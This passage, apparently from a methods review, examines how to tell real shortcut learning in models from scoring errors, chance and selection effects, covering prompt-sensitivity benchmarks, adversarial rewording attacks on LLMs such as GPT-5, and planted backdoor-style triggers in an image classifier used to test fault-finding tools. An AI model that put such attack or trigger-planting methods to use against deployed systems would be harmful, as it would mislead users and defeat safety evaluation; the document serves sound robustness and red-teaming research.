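Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, calling non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning shortcuts for one kind of training. They built one set of images to contain only robust features and another to contain only non-robust ones, then trained models on each set in four ways. One way used labels. The other three did not, and instead trained models to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each model and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with the original images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The figures from Ilyas and colleagues, which used labels alone, had been almost equal,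 at 0.854 and 0.823. Attacks also transferred well between network designs but poorly between kinds of training.

These results challenge the idea that non-robust features are as good as any others, since a model that learns without labels seems to find little use for them. But the test doesn't measure whether a feature is a shortcut. A model trained to fill in hidden patches would probably learn to represent the source tag in the corner of a horse picture, because it would sometimes have to draw the tag. The tag would then count as a truly useful feature, although it is a textbook example of a spurious cue. A ratio of 0.307 also doesn't mean that the non-robust features carried no information. If the original images allowed an accuracy of 90%, that ratio would correspond to an accuracy of 28%, which is well above guessing.

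The relabelling experiment supports the first two of the three claims that make up a shortcut, namely that models depend on non-robust features as a group and that they learn to do so because those features correlate with the label. The third claim, that the model will fail where the correlation breaks, holds by definition under attack. None of these experiments tests whether the correlation also breaks without an attacker, for example in photographs from another camera or another country.

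### Other causes in text

Text models can also have bugs. To look for them, one can retrain the model several times from different starting points and test each copy on the same edited texts. If only the original model flips, the cause is probably a bug in that model. If the copies flip too, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining usually repeats only the fine-tuning. A bug from earlier training on general text would then appear in every copy, even if the task's own data contained no link between cue and label.

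Several other causes are possible, and each predicts something that a shortcut does not. (Random variation between runs and mistakes in scoring can also look like flips, but they arise in the measurement.)

A prediction can flip without a shortcut when the input is near the decision boundary. If the film-review classifier gives a review a score of −0.05, almost any change of wording may flip it, because with limited training data even a word with no real link to praise will get a small weight by chance. Many unrelated harmless edits should then flip the same few reviews, in both directions, and hardly any others. A shortcut moves the score the same way wherever the cue appears, as "films" did in the worked example, so the average shift in score over all inputs helps distinguish a shortcut from these chance effects.

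A model may mishandle "lanky flick" only because the phrase is rare. In that case, equally rare phrases without the suspected cue should cause about as many flips. If the cue causes the flips, those phrases should cause fewer, and the cue should still have its effect in common phrases.

Tokenisation can make a prediction flip without a shortcut. Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word may be one token, while the same word with a typing error becomes three or four, so a change that a reader barely notices can give the model quite different input. To test for this, one can compare two equally harmless misspellings of the same word, one of which changes the number of tokens much more than the other, and also misspell neutral words. If predictions flip mainly when the number of tokens changes a lot, whichever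 word is misspelt, tokenisation is the more likely cause. If nearly all the flips are towards one label, the model may have learned that misspelt texts tend to have that label, which would be a shortcut.

A prediction can also flip because the new wording is harder, even though it means the same thing. "Ben is seven and Ann is two years older" gives Ann's age by simple addition. "Ben is seven, which is two years less than Ann's age" states the same facts, but a reader has to reverse the comparison first. A model that subtracts and answers five may have treated the word "less" as a signal to subtract, or it may have failed at the extra step. Testing a version that needs the same step but doesn't contain "less" would help show which, such as "Ben is seven, and Ann would have to be two years younger to be his age." If the model gets this version wrong about as often, the difficulty is probably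 the cause. If it fails only with "less", and its wrong answer is nearly always five, the word is the more likely cause. Human results can also help, because people should be slower or less accurate on a wording that is really harder.

These causes can occur together. A rare synonym may be split into unusual tokens, and a weak shortcut will mainly flip inputs that are already near the decision boundary. An experimenter can estimate how much the suspected cue contributes by comparing average shifts in score, with a control for each alternative cause, but not by counting flips alone. It is hard to know how often such comparisons lead to the right conclusion without testing them on a model with a planted shortcut.

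## How much of a measured effect is scoring, chance or selection?

The causes discussed so far all lie in the model or its input, but a test can also record a flip that the change of wording did not cause. Most older classifiers return a single label, which is always the same for the same input. A language model writes text, which a person or a program then has to mark. It also usually samples, picking each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An attack searches through many such answers and keeps the failures.

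### Right answers marked wrong

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks, or standard test sets, with every question put into 12 prompt templates. The questions stayed the same, but the templates differed in how they worded the instructions, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the answer.

The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, and ignores the model's written answer. Under this rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Hua and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer, the standard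 deviation fell to 0.005.

A lenient judge could also produce stable scores, by approving nearly everything. But Gemma-2's average under the judge was 0.90, the same as its best result under the rule, and a different judge gave the same average and standard deviation. The rule therefore seems to have been missing right answers. Gemma-2's worst result under the rule, 0.25, is about what guessing would get with four options. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", for example, the model will give every bare option label a tiny probability, and the order of those probabilities may mean very little.

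The problem comes from crude scoring rules, not from rule-based scoring in general. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. The models' ranking was about as stable across templates under this rule as under the judge, with average rank correlations of 0.959 and 0.965.

The templates changed the form of Gemma-2's answers but had much less effect on whether the answers were right. An experimenter who relied on the crude rule would have concluded instead that Gemma-2 depended heavily on how a prompt labels its options.

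Hua and colleagues' human check supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So for more than a quarter of the questions overall, whether the model was right depended on the template. Sampling can't explain this, because the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

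On ARC-Challenge, people marked the answers of Gemma-2, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Its answers to seven of the 50 questions still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right under at least one template, so the changes must have largely cancelled out in the average.

On the other hand, agreement across 12 answers is a demanding standard, because a single disagreement is enough to fail it. If each answer independently had a 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result for its question, all 12 would agree for only 0.974¹², or 73%, of the questions. For GPQA the corresponding per-answer chance is 5.3%.

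### Twenty chances to go wrong

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Suppose that a model answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time, however one words it. An experimenter asks the question once, gets the right answer, and so includes the question in an attack. The attack tries 20 rewordings and succeeds if any of them gets a wrong answer. The chance of success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

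Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with errors that occur at random regardless of wording. An attack that tries 20 rewordings and needs only one error to succeed would have a success rate of 88%. With five rewordings, the rate would be 41%. Even if the model were right 99% of the time, 20 rewordings would produce at least one error on 18% of the questions.

The first section's argument that a flip proves dependence on surface form relied on the model always returning the same output for the same input. For a model that samples its outputs, claim (a) must instead mean that the probability of a correct answer differs between the two wordings, and a single answer to each wording can't show that.

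Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly adds a bias of its own, through regression to the mean. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. On the first run it will get about 80 right. If the experimenter asks those 80 again, without changing a word, the model will get about 70 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy on the selected questions has fallen from 100% to 87.5%. But the model would also get about 10 of the 20 questions it first missed right on a second try, so its accuracy on the full set is still about 80%.

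Several precautions follow, and most of them cost only computing time.

The experimenter can ask the original question as many times as the reworded ones and count successes the same way. In the first example, 20 repeats of the original would also produce at least one error 88% of the time, so the comparison would correctly show no effect of wording. If the experimenter also includes questions the model first got wrong, they can count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The two should roughly balance if an edit only reshuffles uncertain answers.

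Each rewording that flips an answer needs to be run again, because some flips happen by chance. If a model gets each of 100 questions wrong 10% of the time regardless of wording, an attack that tries 20 rewordings of each will collect about 200 wrong answers by chance. Running those rewordings again will leave about 20 wrong, and a third run will leave about two. A rewording that makes the model fail 90% of the time has an 81% chance of failing in both extra runs.

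Finally, researchers should report the average over all rewordings alongside the worst case. In the example, the worst case gets steadily worse as the attack tries more rewordings, but the average stays at 90%.

A recent attack on GPT-5 shows how much these precautions matter. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but other models answer wrongly. They attacked only questions that the target model had first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, GPT-5 got 9.8% of these wrong after one rewording, and 25.3% when an error on any of five rewordings counted.

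If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, GPT-5 would have failed at least one of the five rewordings on about 40% of the questions (1 − 0.902⁵). The actual figure is much lower, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. GPT-5 may be sensitive to the wording of those questions, or its answers to them may be unreliable and often wrong in any wording. Asking the original questions again would distinguish between the two explanations.

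### Thirty runs of each version

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) repeated the original questions as well as the edited ones. Their edit puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before a question. For example, a remark that artists can release records in any year might precede a question about which record a singer released in 2019. Using high-school statistics questions, they collected 30 answers to each original and 30 to versions with an added sentence from each of 26 models. They then subtracted the number of right answers to the original from the number of right answers to the edited versions.

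The differences centred near zero for all 26 models, so the added sentences had no systematic tendency to help or mislead. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that every sentence was neutral, and gains on some questions may well have offset losses on others.

They settled on 30 answers because, in a trial, their estimates stopped moving after about 20. That is plenty for an average over many questions but still coarse for a single one. If the model is right 90% of the time on both versions, the standard error of the difference between two sets of n answers is

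√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n),

which is about 0.08 for n = 30. A gap of up to about 15 percentage points on one question could easily be chance. For a question that the model gets right half the time, it could be 25 points. Someone who looks through hundreds of questions for the largest gap will therefore find impressive ones even if the edit does nothing. Averaged over 100 questions of the first kind, the standard error is below one point.

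Wu and colleagues also used the two sets of answers to score how consistent a model is on each question, and found that a more consistent model is more likely to be right. They compared this score with a simpler one, the agreement among repeated answers to the same unedited prompt. AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On arithmetic word problems, the score based on edits had an AUROC of 0.917 and the simpler one 0.861. On the statistics questions, the figures were 0.597 and 0.577. The edits added some information about which answers are unreliable, but much of it was available without them. We would expect this if many of the questions that seem fragile under edits are ones on which the model's answers vary even without edits.

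### Random edits for models that never vary

Greedy decoding removes the randomness from sampling, so in principle the original prompt gets the same answer every time and repeated runs can't be used to measure chance variation. But on a question near the decision boundary, each rewording still acts rather like a fresh random draw. If a rewording flips the answer, the flip will recur on every re-run, which makes it look systematic.

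The comparison then has to come from other harmless edits that are unrelated to the suspected cue and get as many tries as the edits under test. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, a study of rude prompts. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite, mildly negative ("silly"), insulting, profane or random ("banana", "giraffe"). The seven models used greedy decoding and were limited to single-token answers. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models.

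| Added word | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 59.1% | 28.7% | 33.9% |
| Mildly negative | 62.9% | 59.6% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
| Profane | 62.0% | 46.9% | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| Random | 60.3% | 45.9% | 25.1% | 30.4% |

Swearing at Gemini lowered its accuracy from 59.1% to 46.9%, but random words such as "banana" (last row) lowered it slightly more, so the fall is not good evidence that swearing itself makes a model less accurate. Random words lowered accuracy more than mildly negative words in six of the seven models, and more than profanity in six of the seven.

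Shimgekar and colleagues still see a role for toxicity, because in four models accuracy fell steadily from mildly negative words through insults to profanity. The trend across those three groups suggests that toxicity may contribute something, but it can't be the main explanation, because words with hardly any toxicity do at least as much harm. The random words are an imperfect control, though. Many of them are nouns, whereas the mildly negative words are mostly adjectives, and a noun at the end of a question with a one-word answer might look like a suggested answer. A closer control would use words of the same part of speech and frequency.

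Much of the loss in accuracy also seems to depend on the answer format. When the models could answer freely, most of the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Gemini's accuracy without an added word rose to 79.4%, compared with 77.7% with a random word and 77.5% with a profane one. Even under the one-token limit, moving the profanity from the end of the question to the middle reduced Gemini's loss from about 12 points to about 1. Most of the original effect came from placing an odd word immediately before a forced one-token answer.

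### What averages hide

Repeated runs and random edits help guard against overinterpreting a flip. Comparing average accuracy can instead hide changes, because losses and gains cancel. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that, for 13 models under greedy decoding, average accuracy over rewordings was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions. The study also compared the mark for each original answer with the most common mark across all wordings of the question. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy was 16.9% by either method, but the two marks differed for 23.1% of the questions.

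Some of those changes don't add or remove a right answer. This benchmark had three possible marks (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and a change from incorrect to not attempted leaves accuracy the same. On another benchmark, SimpleQA, an even smaller Qwen model got no question right by either method, but its marks still differed for 9.1% of the questions. Researchers who want to know how many right answers an edit destroys have to count those losses separately.

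The study also reports the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording and the share that it gets right in at least one. Both shares depend on the number of wordings. With nine wordings, a model that is right 90% of the time will be right in all nine for only 39% of questions, and a model that is right 10% of the time will be right at least once for 61%. The study treats a single right answer as a sign of knowledge that the model can't reliably retrieve, since a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers. That is reasonable for such questions, but less so when the model switches between two candidate answers.

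Together, the three measures help show whether a model has learned new facts or become more consistent. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their rewordings and tested it with eight new rewordings per question, keeping those that preserved the meaning. On SimpleQuestions, most of the improvement was in consistency. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4%, and the share of questions the model got right in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, but the share it got right in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

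The clearest example of hidden flips comes from chip design. Engineers describe a circuit in code and add assertions, which are checkable statements about its behaviour. If the code sets x to y when a is true, and otherwise sets x to z when b is true, the assertion for the second case must be that x equals z when a is false and b is true. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, asked two code models to write the assertions for 40 short programs, which required 295 in all.

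Aditi then made three changes that don't affect the circuit's behaviour: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing names with neutral ones such as "id_000", and adding redundant parentheses. The scoring was unusually strict. A program checked the model's condition against the correct one for every combination of true and false values, so an equivalent condition written differently still counted as right. Aditi also read 30 of the lost answers and found no scoring mistakes, though two were wrong because of their format, not their logic.

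| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Order | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Names | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Order | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Names | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 |

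Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy by 9.8 points, even though the model lost 31 of the 159 answers it had first got right (19.5%). Nearly a third of all its answers changed between right and wrong, but average accuracy shows only the net improvement.

The two right-hand columns also show whether the changes went mostly one way. When Aditi renamed the variables, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 21 right answers and gained 18, about what one would expect if the edit only changed uncertain answers at random. With the parentheses it lost 45 and gained 12, which suggests that this edit tends to make the model's answers worse.

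DeepSeek-Coder's changes were also uneven, with 60 gains and 31 losses. A model writes all the assertions for a program in one response, so a single misunderstanding can spoil several of them, and the 91 changes aren't independent. If they were, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 300 trials. To account for the dependence, Aditi estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling whole programs 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy was −2.5 to +21.6 points, which includes zero. Of the six changes in average accuracy, only Qwen2.5-Coder's fall with the parentheses had an interval that excluded zero (−21.3 to −2.2).

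The three edits can also serve as rough controls for one another. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 9.7% of its right answers when the order changed and 10.2% when the names changed. These edits are very different, so almost any harmless rewrite may make this model lose about a tenth of its right answers. It lost 21.8% with the parentheses edit. The extra 12 points or so need a more specific explanation, although the size of that excess is very uncertain with only 40 programs.

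Aditi could not explain the result. Extra parentheses should, if anything, make the logic of a condition easier to follow. Aditi's list of possible causes includes tokenisation, habits learned from the way people usually write code, an interaction with the instructions in the prompt, and the compression that let the models run on a small computer. The learned habits are the most likely of these to involve a shortcut, but the experiment has no condition that separates their effect from that of the other causes.

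## How can a suspected shortcut be confirmed?

Aditi's experiment measured an effect that could have several causes, only one of which would be a shortcut. More edits of the same kind rarely show which cause is responsible. Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model on purpose and see which tests detect it. In an existing model, they can instead choose a cue in advance and change only that cue, or remove the model's reliance on the cue and see whether its mistakes disappear.

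### A planted sentence pattern

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, to link grammar with subject matter. They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 statements covering 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A statement about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", and the model had to supply the last word.

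The researchers then reworded the sentences in several ways. They also put names from one kind of fact into the sentence for another. The table gives accuracy for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (13 billion).

| Wording | 1B, sentence for the right kind of fact | 1B, sentence for another kind | 13B, right kind | 13B, another kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
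| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites, same pattern | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Swapping synonyms lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.91, so an attack that relies on such swaps would have missed the planted link. TextFooler would have done little better, because it only accepts synonyms that are the same part of speech, which leaves the pattern intact.

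Paraphrasing exposes the link in the small model but much less clearly in the large one, whose accuracy fell only to 0.84. Yet the large model did as badly as the small one when the sentence followed the pattern of another kind of fact. A paraphrase only removes the cue, so the model can still use whatever else it has learned about the name in the sentence, whereas the pattern of another kind of fact points to a wrong answer. An attack that only removes a cue can therefore make a model look fairly robust even when it relies heavily on that cue.

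It is less clear what the models learned. "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" has the same parts of speech in the same order as the original sentence. If the small model relied only on that order, it should have done well on such nonsense, but its accuracy was 0.24, no better than on nonsense in another kind's pattern. The synonym version of this sentence keeps the words "is", "to have" and "a", whereas the nonsense keeps only "to". The models may therefore have learned a few small words in a certain order rather than a grammatical pattern. An experimenter who plants a correlation knows that it is in the data, but several properties usually occur together there, and the model may learn one the experimenter didn't intend.

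Shaib and colleagues also conclude that grammar can override meaning, because accuracy stayed high when sentences were replaced with their opposites. But in the opposite of the sentence about Paris, the city is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment", which means much the same as having an association. Other sentences are real opposites, such as one in which two things rarely connect, but these have no single correct answer.

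The pattern may not be a shortcut at all. The sentences deliberately avoid phrases like "is located in" that would reveal the topic, so only the construction of the sentence indicates which fact the experimenters want. In one test, the name was "United Kingdom" and the expected answer was "London", because the pair came from a list of capitals. The model answered "England", but the sentence was the one that had been paired with countries in training. In another, the model was given "Catalonia" in a sentence that had been paired with the type of thing something is. It answered "province", while the scoring required "Spain". Both answers are sensible if the pattern indicates which question is being asked, and the training data gave the model good reason to treat it that way.

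The experiment therefore establishes that the models depend on how the sentence is built (claim a) and that they learned to do so from the planted link (claim b). Claim (c) holds only if we judge that the sentence pattern shouldn't matter, and in this task the pattern is close to being the cue that the task is about. A better design would state the relation in words, as in "Paris lies in the country of", while still giving each relation its own pattern in training. If a model then answered a different question when the same relation was stated in another pattern, it would clearly have taken a shortcut.

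### The same test on models nobody had prepared

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned themselves. They used FlanV2, a training collection that puts older tasks into fixed prompt templates. OLMo-2-7B had definitely trained on it. With synonyms in the templates, OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of tweets with an accuracy of 0.85 "in domain" and 0.48 "across domains". GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. In natural language inference, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.44 to 0.21 for GPT-4o, from 0.53 to 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.84 to 0.81 for Llama-4-Maverick.

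How the templates were sorted probably explains much of these drops. For each input, a template counted as in-domain if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model had answered wrongly. A template that led to a wrong answer once will often do so again after a few words change, whatever caused the first mistake. This is another form of the selection effect described in the previous section. Sorting the templates by their task in the training data would avoid it.

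Some of the figures also seem to rest on very few answers. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on tweets were 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88 for the four kinds of rewording, all multiples of one eighth after rounding. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they can't confirm that those models trained on FlanV2. The planted version is the much stronger half of the study, despite its faults.

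### Planted triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested fault-finding tools by planting 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network predict "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork that made the network predict "cicada". To plant a pasted picture or a style, they altered and relabelled one in 3,000 of the relevant training images. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

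They first tried 16 attribution tools, which produce saliency maps. Even on images that contained a pasted trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

Casper and colleagues next tested seven existing methods and two new ones that build or select images to make the network predict a chosen class, much as an attack does. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method helped people get more than 50% right. The best methods were based on adversarial attacks and searched for patches that looked like something people could recognise.

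*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a best 2023 result of 49%. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, people recognised triggers about 42% of the time, because 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49. One entry in the 2024 competition beat the 49% record. The organisers had hidden four more triggers in the network (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries named all four without a list of options.

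Both of those entries looked for things that affected the altered network but not a normal one. This is a sensible way to find a planted trigger, but it rarely works for a natural shortcut, because a second model trained on the same data has usually learned the shortcut too.

Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, since planting tends to create a very strong association. Their own results suggest that strength isn't the main factor in how easy a trigger is to find. The ordinary objects changed the prediction only 31% to 43% of the time, yet people could find all of them with at least one method. The styles changed it 82% to 100% of the time, but neither the 2023 study nor the competition produced a method that reliably revealed them. A test that finds a planted word or object may therefore still miss shortcuts spread over the whole input,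 such as tone or writing style.

### Changing one named cue

Planting a shortcut shows what a test can detect, but not whether an existing model has a particular shortcut. To check that, a researcher can look through the data for a cue that correlates with the label, then change only that cue and see whether the model's prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand when they cut out the tag on the horse pictures.

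For text, *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for candidate shortcuts. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that aren't needed for the task. It has to express each pattern as a short rule that a program can check, so that every text either fits the rule or doesn't. The program can then count how often the pattern occurs with each label. A second language model edits the texts to remove the pattern, and the program can verify that it is gone.

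Detectors of faked speech show why the choice of edit matters. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, divide the properties of a recording by their origin. Speech synthesis leaves traces in the voice itself, and a detector ought to learn those. Whoever makes the fake also makes incidental choices, such as how much silence to leave around the words. Telephone lines and compression, finally, alter real and fake recordings alike. On this account, a detector has a shortcut if

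1. an incidental property goes with the label in the training data, and
2. the detector's internal representation varies with that property even among recordings with the same traces of synthesis.

Rubio and colleagues checked the first condition without a detector. They measured eleven properties of each recording in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, and found that several properties of the silent parts separated real speech from fake very well. The difference almost vanished in the test recordings of a later collection, ASVspoof 5, because its makers had trimmed the silences.

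For the second condition, they added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. This leaves the traces of synthesis in the voice, so if the detector does worse, it must have been relying on something else. Filtering out a band of frequencies is harder to interpret, because it may remove those traces along with the suspected cue.

The table shows the effect on the detection cost, which combines accepted fakes with rejected real recordings. A detector that ignored its input could not get a cost below 1. The "trimmed" detectors were trained on recordings with some of the silences cut out, among other changes. Rubio and colleagues report each result as a proportion of the cost without edits, and the table gives approximate costs calculated from those proportions.

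| Detector and training data | No edit | Silence after fakes | Noise before fakes | Low frequencies removed from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed, 2019 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.83 |
| Ordinary, both collections | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Trimmed, both collections | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.25 |

Removing frequencies below 2 kHz made every detector perform worse, especially the trimmed ones. A shortcut based on silence can't explain this result, so Rubio and colleagues reasonably conclude that the filter removed legitimate evidence from the voice.

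With noise before the fakes, the ordinary 2019 detector's cost rose by about 6,600%, and the trimmed one's by 42%. The absolute difference is much less dramatic because the ordinary detector's cost started near zero. It rose by about 0.26 and the trimmed detector's by about 0.09, which left the two nearly level. The ordinary detector lost its large lead when the silent parts changed, which is good evidence that the lead depended on them. But the trimmed 2019 detector's cost rose too, so it wasn't "fully decoupled" from silence, although Rubio and colleagues describe the trimmed models that way.

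The same problem with percentages affects their comparison with ASVspoof 2021, where real recordings have less silence at the start. Adding noise before the fakes raised the ordinary detector's cost by about 0.20, from 0.302, which is not far below the rise of 0.26 on the older recordings. As percentages, the rises are 67% and 6,600%, and they take this difference as a sign that the shortcut no longer worked well. A clearer sign is the cost on unedited recordings, which went from 0.004 to 0.302, although telephone transmission also contributed to that increase.

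Another doubt is whether the added silence left the detectors enough speech to judge. They process only 64,600 samples, or about 4.04 seconds. If the program puts four seconds of silence before the speech and then keeps only the first 4.04 seconds of the recording, only 0.04 seconds of speech remain, and any detector would fail. This probably didn't happen, since the ordinary detector's cost was only about 0.26 with silence at the start of every recording, real or fake. Silence after the speech avoids the problem, and it still raised the cost to 0.18.

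The padding also pushed the detector's errors toward accepting recordings as real. Padding only the fakes can cause errors only on fakes. Padding the real recordings as well slightly lowered the ordinary detector's detection cost, so silence must have made real recordings a little more likely to pass as real. A cue that the detector associates with real speech would have this effect. If the padding had merely confused the detector, it should have rejected more real recordings too.

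### Removing the reliance

If a cue causes a model's mistakes, removing the cue's influence should prevent them. Matton and colleagues do this without retraining the model. They make one version of each input for every value the cue can take, then average the model's predictions over those versions.

In one of Matton and colleagues' tasks, a model judges whether the solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is a closing sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect, or is unsure. They planted a link between the cue and the right answer by fine-tuning six models on data in which 95% of wrong solutions, but only 5% of right ones, came with "I think this solution is incorrect". A model that has learned these probabilities exactly, and cannot tell from the solution itself whether it is right, will give it a 5% chance of being right if the user calls it incorrect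 and a 95% chance if the user calls it correct. In the other task, the model decides from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, and the planted cue is the person's gender.

The table gives the AUROC. A score below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank the two classes the wrong way round.

| Link between cue and label in the test | Maths, before | Maths, after averaging | Occupation, before | Occupation, after averaging |
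|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| None | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.747 | 0.924 |
| Same as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.988 | 0.921 |

The bottom row is as informative as the top one. Averaging made the models far better where the cue misled them and worse where it helped. A repair that only made them better at maths would have raised the score in all three rows. The gain and loss together are very good evidence that the closing sentence was responsible. This evidence is easy to obtain, since it only requires test data in which the cue still works.

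Matton and colleagues also varied the strength of the planted link. With no link, the maths models scored 0.706. When 75% of wrong solutions and 25% of right ones came with the "incorrect" sentence, the score on reversed data was 0.380, and at 95% it was 0.062. After averaging, the maths models scored between 0.724 and 0.727 in all three cases. The 75% link did much less harm to the occupation models, which still scored 0.878 on reversed data. This may be because biographies contain plenty of other evidence about the job, whereas these models find it hard to judge a solution and can easily use the user's opinion instead.

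Models without any fine-tuning had a similar weakness in the maths task. They scored 0.113 when the user's opinion was usually wrong and 0.948 when it was usually right, and averaging brought both scores to 0.609. They therefore relied on the opinion, although nobody had planted a link between it and the correct answer. Averaging doesn't show where that reliance came from. In the occupation task, averaging raised the untuned models' score on reversed data only from 0.762 to 0.792. A gain that small might come from averaging several predictions of any kind. Checking this would require a control that averages over edits unrelated to gender.

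The method requires the experimenter to know the cue and all its values beforehand. It can test a suspicion, but it won't produce one.

### When a repair works for another reason

*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model using its internal activity. The method adds an irrelevant condition to maths problems and collects up to 20 that the model solves without the condition but not with it. It then averages the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the activity shifts when the irrelevant condition is present.

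The repair removes this direction from the output of selected parts of the network. If W is the set of weights through which a part writes its output, and d is the direction scaled to length 1, the new weights are

W′ = W − d(dᵀW).

For example, if a neuron adds (3, 4) to the network's internal state and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the repaired neuron adds (0, 4). The repair requires no further training.

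Across five reasoning models and five sets of problems, accuracy with the distraction rose from 53.7% to 65.5% after the repair, and accuracy on the original problems rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. The distraction lowered accuracy by 17.6% relative to the original problems before the repair, and by 2.5% after it. A plausible explanation is that the models had relied on the irrelevant conditions and that the repair stopped them from doing so.

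But Fu and colleagues also tried four methods that limit how much a model writes while reasoning and do not target irrelevant conditions.

| Method | Original problems | With distraction | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 53.7% | 17.6% |
| Budget forcing | 65.3% | 62.4% | 4.4% |
| DEER | 66.4% | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| SEAL | 67.8% | 62.7% | 7.6% |
| Chain-of-Draft | 52.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% |
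| SWEET | 67.2% | 65.5% | 2.5% |

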